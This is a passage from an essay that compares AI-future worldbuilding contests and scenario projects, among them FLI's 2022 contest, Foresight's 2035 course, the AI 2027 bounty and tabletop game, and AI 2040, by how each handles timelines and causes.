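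The introduction also helps explain the origin of the Windfall Trust that FLI now runs, which is the closest thing to a policy result from the 2022 contest. FLI had already included an institution of that name in its 2019 exercise, Earth 2045. The real trust therefore probably owes more to that exercise, and to the Oxford researchers who developed the Windfall Clause, than to any contest entry.

### Three dates instead of 24

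The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, runs worldbuilding contests through its Existential Hope programme. The first was also set in 2045, and Cities of Orare won it in 2024. In the winning world, according to the institute's podcast page *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, people use AI-powered prediction markets called Orare to make policy and share out wealth. The markets spread across Africa and then beyond, governments become less centralised, and health and incomes improve.

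The summary includes no dates and doesn't explain why the first city adopted the markets. The Foresight Institute's summary of the runner-up, Rising Choir, is similar. It describes a world where cheap solar power and batteries deal with climate change and every household has a humanoid robot. Neither summary is good evidence about the entries, because a paragraph promoting a podcast would probably omit dates even if the entry had them. The institute wrote that worldbuilding should lead people to ask what they can do now, but it didn't list a timeline among the things it had asked for.

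The institute then moved the date forward by ten years. With FLI it made a free online course, which the Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* describes as an invitation to share an optimistic vision of 2035. Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet* lists the course's own starting conditions. In this scenario, AI is powerful but still a tool under human direction. Automation has badly disrupted office work, support such as basic income hasn't kept up, and many people are missing out on the benefits of AI.

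FLI's 2022 ground rules guaranteed entrants a world that had avoided catastrophe and had good prospects. The course instead gives them a world with serious problems and still asks for hope, which makes it harder to assume that everything went well.

The worksheet asks what happened in 2030 "to move toward your vision", what happened in 2033, and what marked success in 2035. It asks about no other years on the way to 2035, but several of its other questions ask for what Wood's timeline often lacks:

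- Who drives the development of the technology?
- What obstacle or ethical tension might get in the way?
- What alternative paths could the world have taken?
- What major crisis did the world overcome, and how?
- Which part of the plan might be too idealistic?

Participants answer these questions on the same few pages as those about 2030 and 2033, so they don't have to split dates and causes between two documents as FLI's entrants did. The question about alternatives is also close to the remedy that Hirt and Markman tested, though their baseball fans had to explain a different result, while participants here could describe a different path to the same happy 2035. But the worksheet has only one line for each answer, which is enough to name an obstacle but hardly enough to explain how people got past it.

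The dates also leave a gap. The first is 2030, so someone taking the course in 2026 can skip the next few years, the years people alive now can do most about. The worksheet makes up for this only with a question about one action someone could take today.

In 2026 the institute built a contest on Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, with prizes of $5,000 for the best world and $1,000 in each of five categories, such as the best institution. Entrants had to take the course and then answer open-ended questions by 30 June. The judges looked for worlds close enough to the present "that you could trace a path there". This requirement is much weaker than the timeline rule, because entrants don't have to trace the path as long as a judge can imagine one.

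The course's online gallery shows the opening words of participants' worlds. In The Dawn of the Living Council, "centralized corporate tech networks have failed" by 2035. In The Open Horizon Network, the world has moved entirely away from "profit-driven digital monopolies" by the same year. Both writers treat it as background that some of the richest companies in history have lost their power within about a decade. But the previews cut off after a line or two, and participants following the worksheet open their final summary with a vision statement, so even a carefully explained world would begin with its end state.

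To get a detailed path, the institute commissioned AI Pathways, a project for which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios with timelines after interviews and feedback from 26 people, including Aguirre. In one scenario, AI remains a controllable tool. The other follows "d/acc", the idea of speeding up decentralised and defensive technologies first. The Foresight Institute turned important milestones from both into forecasting questions on Metaculus and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. The comment contest ended in November 2025, but according to Existential Hope's *AI Pathways*, the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030.

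A milestone is useful to forecasters even if the timeline gives no cause for it. They can argue about whether something will happen by 2030 without knowing why the writer chose that year, and by then they will be able to check the answer.

### Contests without a history

The Future of Life Institute didn't repeat the timeline rule in its next two contests, which asked for creative work to persuade or inform the public. Its *Superintelligence Imagined* contest (2024) drew more than 180 entries explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, a short film about television writers who have to make an AI the villain of their next season.

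Two of the other prize-winners did set their work in the future. One team designed six magazine covers about the rise of superintelligence, each with notes and references. A magazine cover is much like a milestone list, since it announces an event and leaves the explanation for the pages inside. The graphic novel ZARA MARS takes place in 2052 on a ship returning from Mars, where the captain discusses the risks of superintelligence with the ship's AI.

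An honourable mention went to Ctrl+Cmd, a video game in which the player runs an AI company and sees how each decision affects the world. A game has to connect causes with effects because the player's actions must change something. Judges can criticise those connections only if the writer has committed to some, and one judge who enjoyed playing Ctrl+Cmd complained that its links between AI projects and their benefit to humanity were unclear and sometimes wrong.

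The second contest, in 2025, was about Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues for building powerful, controllable tools instead of AGI. *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest*, a listing on an effective altruism site, gives a total of more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media about the essay's ideas. Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* allowed any type of creative piece. FLI's 2022 rules had required hopeful futures to include AGI, but by 2025 it was promoting a future without AGI. This change may be one reason it didn't run the worldbuilding contest again, although it could have asked for a timeline to a world of controllable tools.

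Contests outside FLI have also mostly asked for finished stories. Grist's *Imagine 2200 contest submissions* asks for climate fiction of 2,500 to 5,000 words, set at any future date. The Future Vision XPRIZE of 2026 collected short films. Braden Kelley's *Future Vision XPRIZE* recommends 50 of them, including one about a space trucker hauling an asteroid to Earth. That story doesn't need a yearly history, and a five-minute film has no room for one.

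### Paying for rival forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, took the opposite approach from FLI by starting with the present and leaving the ending open. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story of the next few years with two alternative endings, and the team aimed for "predictive accuracy". Its *About Us* page offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The page sets no length, end date or number of events for these scenarios, but the team named three existing ones that would have been good enough.

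Within weeks the AI Futures Project had one response to discuss, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline* by Yitzi. In it, a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power, and the rapid acceleration of AI described in *AI 2027* doesn't happen until the 2030s. The project agreed that this could happen but didn't say whether it had paid Yitzi the bounty.

In its reply, the team supposed that a crash, a war and unrest each have a 30% chance. A writer who works forward from the present and chooses the most likely outcome at every step will leave out all three. But if the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a history without shocks is probably wrong. The chance that all three happen, as in Yitzi's history, is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

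FLI's entrants wrote their histories backward from a good ending, and a scare was useful to their plots whether or not it was likely. Histories written this way may therefore include too many convenient crises, whereas forecasts may include too few crises overall.

One of the three scenarios that the project named as good enough, *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, covers 16 years, the closest in span to a contest timeline. In the discussion below it, readers argued about whether AI companies with armies of robots would by then have replaced the US government. One pointed out that the scenario doesn't mention the companies in the mid and late 2030s. The writer could cover each year at any length, but still lost track of some of the most powerful actors in the story after about ten years.

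Other people have written timelines forward from the present without a prize. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* took three Sundays to write, and its author called the endings especially weak. Writing it led the author to examine some details more closely and to stop endorsing a few of them. Based on Koehler's review, we would expect writers to become more confident in their stories, but this author had no fixed ending to defend and could change any part that looked wrong.

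The project's tabletop exercise replaces the single author with 8 to 14 people, who spend four hours playing the governments, companies and AI systems involved. The game starts in the April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when a US company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Of more than 30 games, most ended in superintelligence, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few ended in a world war.

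This format deals with resistance better than any of the written ones. The person playing China will look for ways to stop the American player's plan, while an entrant writing alone has to invent that opponent and argue their side fairly. The drawbacks are that players can't aim at a good 2045 and that four hours is too short to think through 18 years.

### A hopeful ending written step by step

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is apparently the commenter kokotajlod who complained under FLI's launch post that entrants would set the world to "easy mode". In July 2026 he and five colleagues, named in *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026), published a hopeful history that depends on what governments decide to do.

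The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team spent most of a year working it out step by step. They also sketched rival plans, such as a much longer delay, though one of the writers admitted that these shorter scenarios have less detail and ambiguous endings.

Like FLI's entrants, the team chose a good outcome and wrote a history that reaches it, but readers could challenge particular steps. One commenter argued that limits on giant data centres would fail if researchers kept publishing their ideas, because somebody might find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted the law to restrict such research. A team member answered that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked the commenter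 how his version could last, since the US and China would both know the dangerous method and either could use it in secret.

Another reader took the plan to assume that the treaty would eventually collapse, so the delay is useful mainly for the safety research done in the meantime. If that reading is right, the plan includes a kind of failure that is rare in the nine histories from FLI's contest.

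### What a comparison can tell us

The table compares the designs by what they fixed in advance and what they left to participants.

| Design | End date | Starting conditions | Timeline | What participants explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth 2045 (2019) | 2045 | Nearly the whole world | Supplied, with gaps to fill | How to extend the history |
| FLI's contest (2022) | 2045 | Seven ground rules | Two events and a data point for every year | Safety, power, wealth and more, on a question sheet |
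| Foresight's first challenge | 2045 | None mentioned | None mentioned | What people could do now |
| Foresight's course and 2026 challenge | 2035 | AI is a tool, with job losses and unequal access | Questions about 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Obstacles, a crisis, other paths, weak points |
| FLI's contests of 2024 and 2025 | None | None | None | The dangers of superintelligence, or the ideas in an essay |
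| *AI 2027* bounty | None | The present | Not required | Whatever makes a strong alternative |
| Tabletop exercise | None | *AI 2027* in April 2027 | Players create it | What each player does next |

Without a timeline rule, the short contest entries seem to jump to the end state, while the long scenarios explain the middle years in more depth than most of FLI's entrants did. This doesn't show that the rule helps beginners or holds back experts, because the two groups of writers would probably have produced very different work under any rule. The long scenarios come from people who chose to write a history and had no word limit, and *AI 2040* took six people most of a year, whereas Foresight's participants needed only a 90-minute course.

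The designs are all weaker in the distant years. Only four of the 27 events in FLI's 2019 set fall after 2035, the companies disappear from *A History of the Future* in the mid-2030s, and Wood gives few causes after 2028. Only one of the three had a yearly quota, so the quota is unlikely to be the main reason.

Cities of Orare and Peace Through Prophecy offer the closest to a fair comparison. Both won prizes for a hopeful 2045 in which prediction markets improve government, and only FLI is known to have required a yearly history. Wagner's account is much fuller, with a start in China in 2024 and a reason for other governments to copy it. However, he gave that reason in his answers to FLI's question sheet, so the detail may come from the questions rather than the timeline. To separate these effects, an organiser would have to give everyone the same 2045, questions and word limit, and ask a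 random half for a yearly timeline.
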